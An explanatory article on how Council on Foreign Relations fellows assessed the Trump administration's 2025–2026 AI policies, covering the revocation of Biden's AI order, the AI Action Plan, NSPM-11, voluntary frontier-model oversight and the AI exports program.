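# The Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program on Trump's AI policy and the 2025 AI Action Plan

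## The program, its writers and the policies they judged

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is a research program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank. In 2025 and 2026 its fellows and other CFR colleagues wrote about the artificial intelligence (AI) policy of President Donald Trump's second administration. Trump began in January 2025 by revoking his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI order. Six months later the White House published a full strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan). The administration wanted fewer rules for AI companies at home and more sales of American AI abroad. It also had to decide which countries could buy the best American chips.

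### CFR and the program

CFR, founded in 1921, is a membership organization and think tank that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Its research arm, the David Rockefeller Studies Program, has more than eighty full-time and adjunct fellows. CFR's funding rules matter here because technology companies have a large financial stake in AI policy. According to CFR's *Living Our Values*, companies can join as corporate members but cannot pay for research projects, and foundations that give money have no say in the results. CFR accepts no money from foreign governments, and the only US government money it accepts covers part of the cost of hosting visiting military, intelligence and diplomatic fellows.

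The Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program studies how technology is changing global power, economic competition and international security. AI is one of its subjects, along with cyber threats to critical infrastructure, the fragmentation of the global digital ecosystem, and relations between governments and technology companies. Its fellows approach AI rules from a foreign policy perspective, and are likely to consider the effects on China or American allies before the effects on consumers.

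In November 2026 the program listed six experts. Its director, Adam Segal, has written books on Chinese technology and the geopolitics of cyberspace. Jim Baker is senior fellow for strategic competition, and Tony Oweke is a research fellow on AI. Kat Duffy, senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy, also runs the Council on Foreign Relations' *LEAD AI*, a foundation-funded project on how institutions use AI. Catherine Powell is an adjunct fellow for women and foreign policy. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is the council's senior fellow for technology and innovation.

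Horowitz's place in the program is somewhat unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations' March 2026 list included only Segal, Baker, Duffy and Oweke. But when CFR appointed Horowitz, it announced in *CFR Welcomes Michael C. Horowitz as Senior Fellow* that he would write mainly on defense technology and also contribute to the digital program's work. He runs a separate CFR program on defense and national security with the nuclear security fellow Erin Dumbacher. His 2025 articles are probably best read as those of a close contributor.

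### Joint work, separate opinions

Much of CFR's writing on Trump's AI policy involved more than one of its programs. CFR published "The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan" on July 24, 2025, the day after the plan came out. CFR's *Defense Technology* index lists seven authors, but only Duffy was on the digital program's list in March 2026. The others were Horowitz; Dumbacher; Jessica Brandt, a fellow for technology and national security; Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative; and Sebastian Mallaby and Jonathan Hillman, whose field is economics.

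Segal and Duffy joined Horowitz, Brandt, Vinh Nguyen and Chris McGuire for another collective article in January 2026, "How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence". McGuire specializes in export controls, the rules that forbid sending certain technology abroad or require a government license for it. He joined CFR in November 2025, after most of the year's big decisions, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies* (2025) places him in Doshi's China initiative, outside the digital program. CFR's president, Michael Froman, has also written on AI.

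CFR takes no institutional positions on policy, so none of these judgments, including those in its president's articles, is CFR's own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with CEO of Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2025), for example, carries the standard CFR notice that a work "represents the views and opinions solely of the author".

Posts on Net Politics, the program's blog, also don't necessarily reflect the views of Segal or others in the program. CFR started the blog partly to introduce new voices, according to its *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*, and guest bloggers have written many of the posts. The label "from Net Politics and Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program", which appeared on a January 2025 post about Trump's first AI order, only identifies where the post was published.

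Several of these writers had recently worked in the administration whose policies Trump set out to undo:

- Segal was a senior adviser in the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy from April 2023 to June 2024, and led the work on its international cyberspace and digital strategy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Adam Segal*.
- Horowitz worked at the Defense Department from April 2022 to August 2024, by the dates in the résumé of Horowitz (2024). He announced his most senior post there, deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities, in July 2023.
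- McGuire served on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy, from 2022 to 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* credits him with crafting and implementing all of the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls.
- Doshi was on the same council from 2021 to 2024, as deputy senior director for China and Taiwan, according to ITIF's *Rush Doshi*.

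Brandt also came from government, where she ran the intelligence community's center on foreign influence operations through the 2024 election. Baker advised cabinet officials across five administrations and most recently headed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which produces long-range strategic studies.

It is hard to say from outside how far this history shaped anyone's opinions. The connection is closest for McGuire, who helped build the system of limits on chip sales to China that he defends. That is a reason to check his arguments with some care, but it is also why he knows how the rules work in practice. He was a career official who served under three presidents, not a campaign appointee.

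### What the administration did in 2025

Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, in October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also revoked many of Biden's other actions. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the move had been expected for months.

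Three days later, on January 23, Trump signed his own AI order, Executive Order 14179. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. The White House mistakenly credited this second order with revoking Biden's, which Trump had already revoked.

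Vice President JD Vance took the message abroad on February 11. The occasion was the AI Action Summit in Paris, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted together with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Vance had come, he told the audience, to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) records the four points he then made:

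1. American AI would stay the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the "partner of choice" for countries adopting the technology.
2. Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. American AI would remain free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn it into a tool of authoritarian censorship.
4. The administration would see to it that AI created jobs.

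More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration at the summit supporting open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*. A spokesman for the British prime minister insisted that Britain's decision had nothing to do with Washington. He complained that the text was vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

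On January 15, in the last week of Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued the diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips and model weights (the trained parameters of an AI model) according to the group in which it placed each country. Companies were to start complying on May 15. On May 13 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promised a replacement, citing the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the old rule would have relegated to "second-tier status". The same day, the bureau also warned companies about the risks of using certain AI chips from Huawei, the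 Chinese technology company, and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

The Action Plan followed on July 23, almost exactly 180 days after Trump asked for it. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, lists three authors for the Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also national security adviser. They recommended more than 90 actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

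The law firm Sidley summarizes three executive orders that Trump signed to go with the plan. One promotes exports of the full AI stack, a package of everything a customer needs to run AI (chips, data centers and cloud services, models, and applications). Another speeds up federal permits for building data centers. The third directs federal agencies to buy AI models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

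### The administration's case

All these steps rest on an argument about costs and timing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called the requirements of the Biden order "unnecessarily burdensome" and warned that they would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. Vance argued in Paris that restricting AI development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A large company can afford a compliance department and a start-up often cannot, so a rule that looks neutral may protect the firms already ahead. He cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a warning, saying that smaller firms face endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines and that some have simply blocked European users.

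His evidence was European and did not show what Biden's order had done to any American company. Vance also credited America's lead to an "open regulatory environment", yet the order had been in force for almost fifteen months, ending three weeks before he spoke. If the environment was still open, the order had not closed it. The administration does have an answer. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, says that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage". On that view, most of the harm was still to come, and it made sense to act before companies had built their products around the rules.

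The other half of the case concerns the race with China. According to The Washington Times (2025), Vance told the Paris audience that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building dependable power plants and chip factories. Selling is also part of the case. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the claim that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits.

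The mechanism is presumably that each sale makes the next one easier. A foreign bank or ministry buys American chips and cloud services, its engineers learn to work with American models, and local companies write software that runs on them. By the time a Chinese supplier arrives with a cheaper offer, switching is expensive. Under this argument, a government that holds back exports out of caution leaves the customer to someone else, even when the caution is sensible in itself.

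The administration proposed to sell American AI to some countries but not others. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes a speech in which Kratsios spoke of "a strategy of both promotion and protection". In May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

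### Three disputes

The CFR writers have three main disputes with the administration's AI policy. One is about how much oversight AI needs. The administration treats rules mainly as a handicap in the AI race. But a hospital or a foreign government may hesitate to buy a system that nobody has tested, so some oversight could help sales. Duffy's LEAD AI project includes a similar question, whether trustworthy use could set American AI apart from what other countries offer.

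Another question is whether other countries will accept American AI on the administration's terms. Vance said in Paris that America "wants to partner with all of you", but also that it "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. European leaders were willing to compromise to some extent. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape but said that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", and Macron called for global rules. The administration is therefore offering these countries American AI while also making a demand about their own laws.

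The last dispute is over who should get the chips. Promotion and protection are easy to combine when the customer is an ally such as Britain or Japan, but they conflict over China, which is both the rival in the AI race and an enormous market. Selling there would earn money for American chipmakers and might keep Chinese developers dependent on them, but it would also give those developers the computing power they need to catch up. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to Chinese customers. The H200 is far more powerful than any chip Nvidia had been free to sell them under the earlier limits.

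## Revoking the Biden AI order and what replaced it

*Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) describes the main duties Biden's order placed on AI companies and federal agencies. Large labs such as Google and OpenAI had to report to the government, and agencies had to guard against harm to the public when they used AI. Biden's officials also set up the AI Safety Institute to make sure leading models did not pose excessive risks to society.

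The Trump administration thought these controls were unnecessary. The best argument for that view is probably that older laws already cover much of the harm AI could do. A lender that discriminates is breaking the law whether or not a model made the decision, so separate AI rules may add more paperwork than protection. According to Axios (2025), companies had asked the government to focus on specific risks and assess how existing laws applied to AI. Trump also objected to the values he saw in Biden's approach. In his January 2025 order, as quoted by MeriTalk, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

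### What the repeal changed

Michael Horowitz wrote that the repeal of Biden's order had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks it gave them. His piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, appeared on Net Politics on January 24, 2025, the day after Trump signed his own order. Revoking Biden's order did not withdraw the guidance that agencies had already written under it. The advocacy group ARI also expected some of the order's products to survive unless the new administration specifically objected to them, though it thought others were vulnerable.

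This argument is weaker for AI companies than for agencies, because the companies had an ongoing duty to report to the government, and that duty lost its basis when Trump revoked the order.

Horowitz thought the real decision lay in the 180-day review of what agencies had done under Biden. He singled out M-24-10, a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that told agencies how to adopt AI and reduce its risks. A second memo, on buying AI, followed in October 2024, and agencies then published plans for complying. Trump gave OMB sixty days to revise both memos, and Horowitz expected the revisions to show whether the government's approach to AI would change a little or a lot.

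Biden's order and M-24-10 only partly covered the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. A separate memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, governed how national security agencies used AI and required them to run pilot projects with frontier models, the most capable at the time. That memorandum was now also up for review.

Trump's order did not mention the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. The institute worked with companies to track advances in frontier AI and to check that new commercial models would not, for example, help someone design a biological weapon. Horowitz wanted to strengthen the institute, and cited research suggesting that it should be the focal point for the government's work with companies and allies on frontier AI.

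He saw three ways the review could go, and did not predict which the administration would choose:

- It might keep the policies that supported American leadership and strip out the parts it considered a burden. It could leave most of the national security memorandum in place, for example, but cut reporting requirements.
- It might repeal all the main Biden policies and start afresh, which could leave agencies unsure of the rules for longer.
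- It might repeal them and put nothing in their place. Each agency would then go its own way, without common rules on matters such as buying AI.

### The budget office memos

The budget office replaced its guidance in April 2025, shortly after the sixty-day deadline. Memo M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. The new memos rescinded the old ones, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the two sets and finds the continuity "more striking than the change".

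Every agency still needs a chief AI officer, a post the Biden administration created, and must still keep an inventory of its AI uses. The main safeguards also survived. Biden's budget office had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. Trump's budget office merged them into a single "high-impact" category, which includes medical diagnostics and biometric identification. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects in writing before using it, then monitor it and make sure that people can intervene.

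The new memos are looser in some places and stricter in others. The list of high-impact uses no longer includes election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. Agencies also had until April 2026 to comply, whereas the old deadline was December 1, 2024. But an agency that exempts a system from the safeguards must now disclose the waiver publicly, and vendors may not train commercial models on nonpublic government data unless the agency explicitly agrees. The budget office also urged agencies to "maximize" their use of American AI, which fits Trump's wider policy.

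All this is closest to the option of keeping much and cutting burdens, but how much it changed in practice is less certain. Brookings published its comparison in May 2025, too early to observe compliance, and noted that the rules will bind contractors only if agencies write them into regulations or contracts. In August, Sebastian Elbaum and Maximilian Hippold argued on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics* blog that agencies were still adopting AI in silos, despite directives from presidents of both parties. Horowitz had associated that kind of fragmentation with having no common policy, but apparently a common policy was not enough to prevent it.

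### The AI Safety Institute

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the administration narrowed the government's AI safety work to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and gave lower priority to bias, privacy and misinformation.

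The administration therefore kept the institute but cut its remit, leaving in place some of the security work Horowitz cared about most. The Action Plan later gave the renamed center a role in evaluating models, but the center probably lacked the strength he wanted. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (2025), a think tank, described the government as "playing catch-up" with a handful of companies that held most of the technical expertise. The think tank also warned that labs' voluntary promises to share information would probably not be enough as the labs came to have more to lose from openness.

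### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Biden's national security memorandum lasted until June 5, 2026, when Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

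The worry about vendors is the stronger part of his case. If a military unit relies on an AI system during an operation and the company that made it can switch it off, the company has a veto over a decision that belongs to elected leaders and the officers under them. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change a system without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

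These provisions arose from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

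Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen assessed the memorandum, NSPM-11, in separate essays for CFR, published as *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, is CFR's senior fellow for AI but does not belong to the digital program. Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in the memorandum. He approved of its emphasis on a human chain of command in which commanders answer for how their forces use AI, an idea he also found in Biden's version. Trump wanted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons updated within 90 days. Horowitz called updating it common sense, though he could not yet judge what the update would contain.

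Horowitz had helped write the Biden-era policies, so he was partly judging whether his own work had survived. But Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and largely agreed with him. Shanahan did not see "a dramatic break" and approved of the emphasis on testing and control. He was more worried about the autonomous weapons directive, because he thought 90 days was enough time for modest changes but not for an overhaul.

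Nguyen praised the way Trump combined speed with safeguards. He wrote that Washington depends on models it did not build and could not replicate, so it has to find other ways to trust them. NSPM-11 does this by having agencies buy from several competing companies and test systems before and during use. Biden's officials had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas the new approach brings testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract.

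Both men also had serious criticisms. Nguyen thought that Trump had settled who controls a system after the military buys it, but not whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what the military may lawfully do with it. He wanted Congress to write the limits into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. His larger objection was that promises of accountability mean little unless the people enforcing them respect checks and balances, and he thought the White House had shown over eighteen months that it did not.

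The privacy group EPIC (2026) rejected the idea that NSPM-11 kept the important safeguards. It accused the administration of "lip service" to civil liberties while giving agencies little idea of how to protect them. The criticism has some merit, since Trump left much of the detail to later documents, including a governance policy, due in 90 days, that was to follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 where appropriate. Horowitz's claim of continuity is convincing for the principles, but whether it holds in practice depends on those later documents and the people applying them.

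### Oversight of AI companies returns, voluntarily

The administration replaced each of Biden's main documents on the government's own use of AI but kept much of their content. Private labs' duty to report, however, ended in January 2025, and the administration's orders that year imposed no comparable duty.

By the spring of 2026 this was harder to defend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software without human help, and officials wanted to see such models before hackers could use them. In May Trump nearly issued an order with a 90-day review period, but he pulled it over concerns that the delay would hurt American labs competing with China. The order he signed on June 2 asks companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Compliance is voluntary, though ten days after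 the signing the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The aim is to give defenders a head start. The NSA runs a classified process for deciding which models are covered, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse through which AI companies, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure can find flaws and distribute fixes. Brennan Center researchers noted that the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for setting up the classified tests. None of these agencies is part of the Commerce Department, which houses the institute that Horowitz had wanted at the center of such work.

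In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), Matthew Ferren, a CFR international affairs fellow, called the order an important first step but doubted that a head start would be enough. Finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. A school district or water plant may lack the staff to install the fixes, and the federal government, which would have to coordinate the effort, had substantially cut its cybersecurity workforce. Other models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download, might soon acquire the same abilities.

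Nguyen, who wrote half of the article, noted that only the labs can see what their newest models do, and that the government "cannot assess what it cannot see". Early access could solve that problem if both sides cooperate honestly, but it is hard to decide which models to examine. A narrow definition would miss dangerous ones, while a broad one would overwhelm the few people qualified to test them. A model that seems harmless on its own may also become dangerous once someone connects it to other software. Biden's reporting rules had been one way to get information from the labs, whereas Trump was now asking for access that companies could refuse.

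### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's safeguards as controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

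In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who is also outside the program, found these ideas sensible but noted that nothing compels a company to carry them out. He pointed out that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the safeguards, and that no one could ever prove that a company had broken such a promise. They use the firmer word "will" only when they agree to meet regularly to set standards. Even this agreement to meet might matter, because competitors who coordinate can run into antitrust law, and Trump's signature could suggest that his officials would not object.

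Martin's more important argument was about money. When a company uses its limited engineers and computing power to make models safer, it has less left for making them more capable, which is what brings in customers. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 even as its revenue grew more than tenfold. Executives may want to slow down, but Martin expected them to do so only if safety failures cost more than falling behind, and the accord does not change those costs.

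Trump answered that the accord is "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. A more practical defense is that the companies understand their models best, and that detailed rules could, as Vance had argued in Paris, hold the industry back and protect the largest firms. But self-regulation could also protect the largest firms, because six dominant companies that meet to write their own standards could write them to suit themselves.

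In early October the administration created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks and planned a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so it was unclear what they could do to a company that ignored them.

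Nguyen was more hopeful than Martin about self-regulation. In September he had argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments were only a start and that real safety would need enforceable standards and independent oversight. After the accord, he looked for a way to build such standards and oversight on what Trump and the companies had agreed. In the Council's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that polices American brokers. Clayton had overseen it as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

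Under Nguyen's proposal, the six companies would form the core of a similar body for AI, but they would not decide alone what counts as safe. Banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups would also join. These members could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice. A national laboratory could help choose what to test, and allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could comment. Nguyen also wanted the government and the new body to agree on how companies should report serious incidents.

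The comparison with finance shows how much government support the plan would need. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to the financial body, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. An AI company, by contrast, could leave a voluntary group. Nguyen expected the task force to consider whether an executive order or a law should give the government enforcement powers over the new body. Such powers would partly answer Martin's objection.

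## The AI Action Plan: what the fellows endorsed and what they criticized

The Action Plan has three pillars. In AGORA's copy of the text, the innovation pillar would have federal agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI funding, and limit the funding if the rules might make that funding less effective. It would also set up test sites around the country where companies and researchers could quickly try out AI tools, provided they shared their data and results. The infrastructure pillar would exempt many data centers from a full environmental review and open federal land to data centers and their power plants. Under the diplomacy and security pillar, the Commerce Department would put together packages of American AI to sell abroad, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test whether frontier models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

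CFR published its experts' reactions the next day in *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*. Brandt, Duffy and five others each wrote a short separate entry, so praise from one does not imply that the others agreed. Only Duffy belonged to the digital program. Doshi wrote about the tension between the plan and the administration's chip sales to China.

### What they endorsed

Duffy thought the plan set "important, constructive priorities" for AI at home, such as building more capacity and preparing workers for the changes ahead. She also liked its support for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers computing power, data and models. The administration reasoned that anyone who wants large-scale computing power must often sign a long contract with a big cloud company, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. Duffy welcomed the planned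 tests of frontier models too, though her wording, "at least some systematic evaluation", suggests she would have liked more.

Horowitz saw large parts of the plan as a continuation of what both parties had already supported, including its proposals on open-weight models, AI literacy, national security testing and biosecurity. The biosecurity proposal is stricter than most of the plan. It would require institutions that receive federal research money to order synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the administration wanted to enforce this instead of relying on the institutions' assurances.

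For the Pentagon, Horowitz's top choice was a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems. He argued that the military needs to test such systems this way before it can trust them enough to use them widely. The administration similarly listed distrust and a lack of clear standards among the reasons that sectors such as healthcare have been slow to adopt AI. The plan is closer to the CFR fellows' views on this subject than Vance's speech in Paris was.

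### Exporting the full stack

The AI Action Plan repeats the administration's main argument for exports, warning that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error" that sends customers to America's rivals.

Hillman agreed, and explained that Huawei kept winning foreign customers despite security concerns because it could supply hardware, software, training and, most importantly, financing together. A small developing country may lack both the money to pay up front and the engineers to combine parts from several suppliers, and sometimes the Chinese offer is the only one it gets. Duffy expected federal incentives for American packages to be controversial but thought they would help American companies compete with China's heavily subsidized products.

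Hillman also wanted the program to focus on emerging markets, and he feared that involving so many agencies would slow it down. The plan gives a role to six government bodies, including the Export-Import Bank and the State Department.

The program did start slowly. Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department began taking applications on April 1, 2026. But interest from American companies was strong. By the June 30 deadline, they had formed consortia and submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

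On November 16 Commerce chose the first 33 packages. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after Trump's term "Super Intelligence". Each package had to cover every layer, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, American commercial diplomats will show the chosen packages to foreign buyers on a "menu", and the government will speed up export reviews and give the packages priority when it refers projects for federal financing.

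The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) notes that selection brings government support but no export contract. Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, and some are already well known abroad. Salesforce, for example, says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) had warned against approving deals that companies would pursue anyway, and urged the administration to use the program as economic statecraft instead.

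A fair test would be whether a country about to buy from Huawei buys an American package instead, but it is too early to tell. On November 30, Commerce was due to open a second route for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This may suit a buyer that already has a data center, but it moves away from the complete package that Hillman thought made Huawei so successful.

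U.S. policy also shows little sign yet of the focus on emerging markets that he wanted. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that allows tens of billions of dollars in American chip exports, but Qatar is a rich Gulf state that can easily pay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions.

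### Funding, danger thresholds and military use

Horowitz worried most that much of the plan would never be carried out. He noted that many of the recommended actions had no specified funding, and that the administration was cutting science and technology research inside and outside government. The administration could reply that only Congress can appropriate money, so the plan draws on existing programs, such as research grants for small businesses. But the proving ground Horowitz wanted shows the problem with this approach, because the administration endorsed it before knowing the cost. The Pentagon's first task is to work out what the facility would require, including its resources.

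The export program has run into a similar problem. When the 78 applications came in, officials warned that the Commerce and State Departments did not have enough staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy, IANS reported.

Brandt praised the administration for wanting to test frontier models for national security risks and to help companies guard them against theft. Spending billions on data centers does little good, she noted, if China can steal the trained models. But she could not tell what would happen if a test found that a model had become dangerous. The leading companies had promised to pause deployment in that case unless they had sufficient safeguards, but nobody had settled what those safeguards should be or who would decide whether they were sufficient.

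Testing alone does not make a model safer. If government testers find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the company may answer that its filters block such requests. The plan does not make anyone responsible for judging whether those filters are good enough.

Dumbacher thought some military uses of AI should be off-limits. She approved of the armed forces using it for office work and faster data processing, and thought more uncrewed systems could give leaders more options in a crisis. But she wanted to keep AI out of qualitative intelligence analysis and strategic early warning, the systems used to detect a nuclear attack. More generally, she would exclude it wherever an unexplained error could be catastrophic.

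The administration argues that the United States must move quickly and "aggressively adopt" AI to keep its military lead, while making sure the technology is secure and reliable. The plan partly agrees with Dumbacher, acknowledging that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes more research into how models work and how to control them. That research may help eventually, but the plan doesn't include the guidance Dumbacher asked for on what commanders should not use AI for in the meantime.

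### Allies or markets

The administration treats selling AI abroad and strengthening alliances as a single project. William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of international trade, argued in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke of "deepening ties with allies and partners" in an International Trade Administration statement. There is a good argument for this approach, since an ally that buys American AI gets some of the best technology in the world without having to rely on a Chinese supplier, and the United States gets a customer with a reason to stay close.

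Duffy's strongest criticism was that the plan undermined this project with "dogmatic rhetoric and competing impulses". She wrote that it treated even longstanding allies as "mere markets to be captured" for the sake of American supremacy. Such language might appeal to audiences at home but would sound very different abroad.

The documents partly support her view. According to CyberScoop, Trump's July 2025 export order is intended to achieve worldwide adoption of American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" and "continued technological dominance". A foreign minister would presumably struggle to defend a purchase at home on those terms. The plan also includes a threat to allies that supply adversaries with technology the United States is withholding. Under the plan, Washington should consider imposing tariffs on them or using a rule that extends American export controls to certain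 goods made abroad with American technology.

The administration wanted to use America's position in international bodies to promote its approach to AI and counter China's. Duffy's second point was that recent State Department firings had fallen disproportionately on people and offices with technological expertise. The United States had also decided to leave the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, both of which want to shape how AI develops. Horowitz made much the same argument about the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union, where countering Chinese influence would mean paying for staff. This criticism seems hard for the administration to answer, because if the United States sends nobody to a standards meeting, other countries will draft the standards.

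Finally, Duffy observed that big markets such as India and the European Union were trying to depend less on any outside supplier, American or Chinese. If so, a better sales pitch might not win them over.

India's February 2026 summit supported her account of what these countries want. Prime Minister Narendra Modi built it around fair access to AI, climate resilience and inclusive growth. Froman wrote in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that the leaders there worried more about a few rich countries taking most of the benefits of AI than about AI becoming too powerful. They wanted some degree of "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI their countries depend on.

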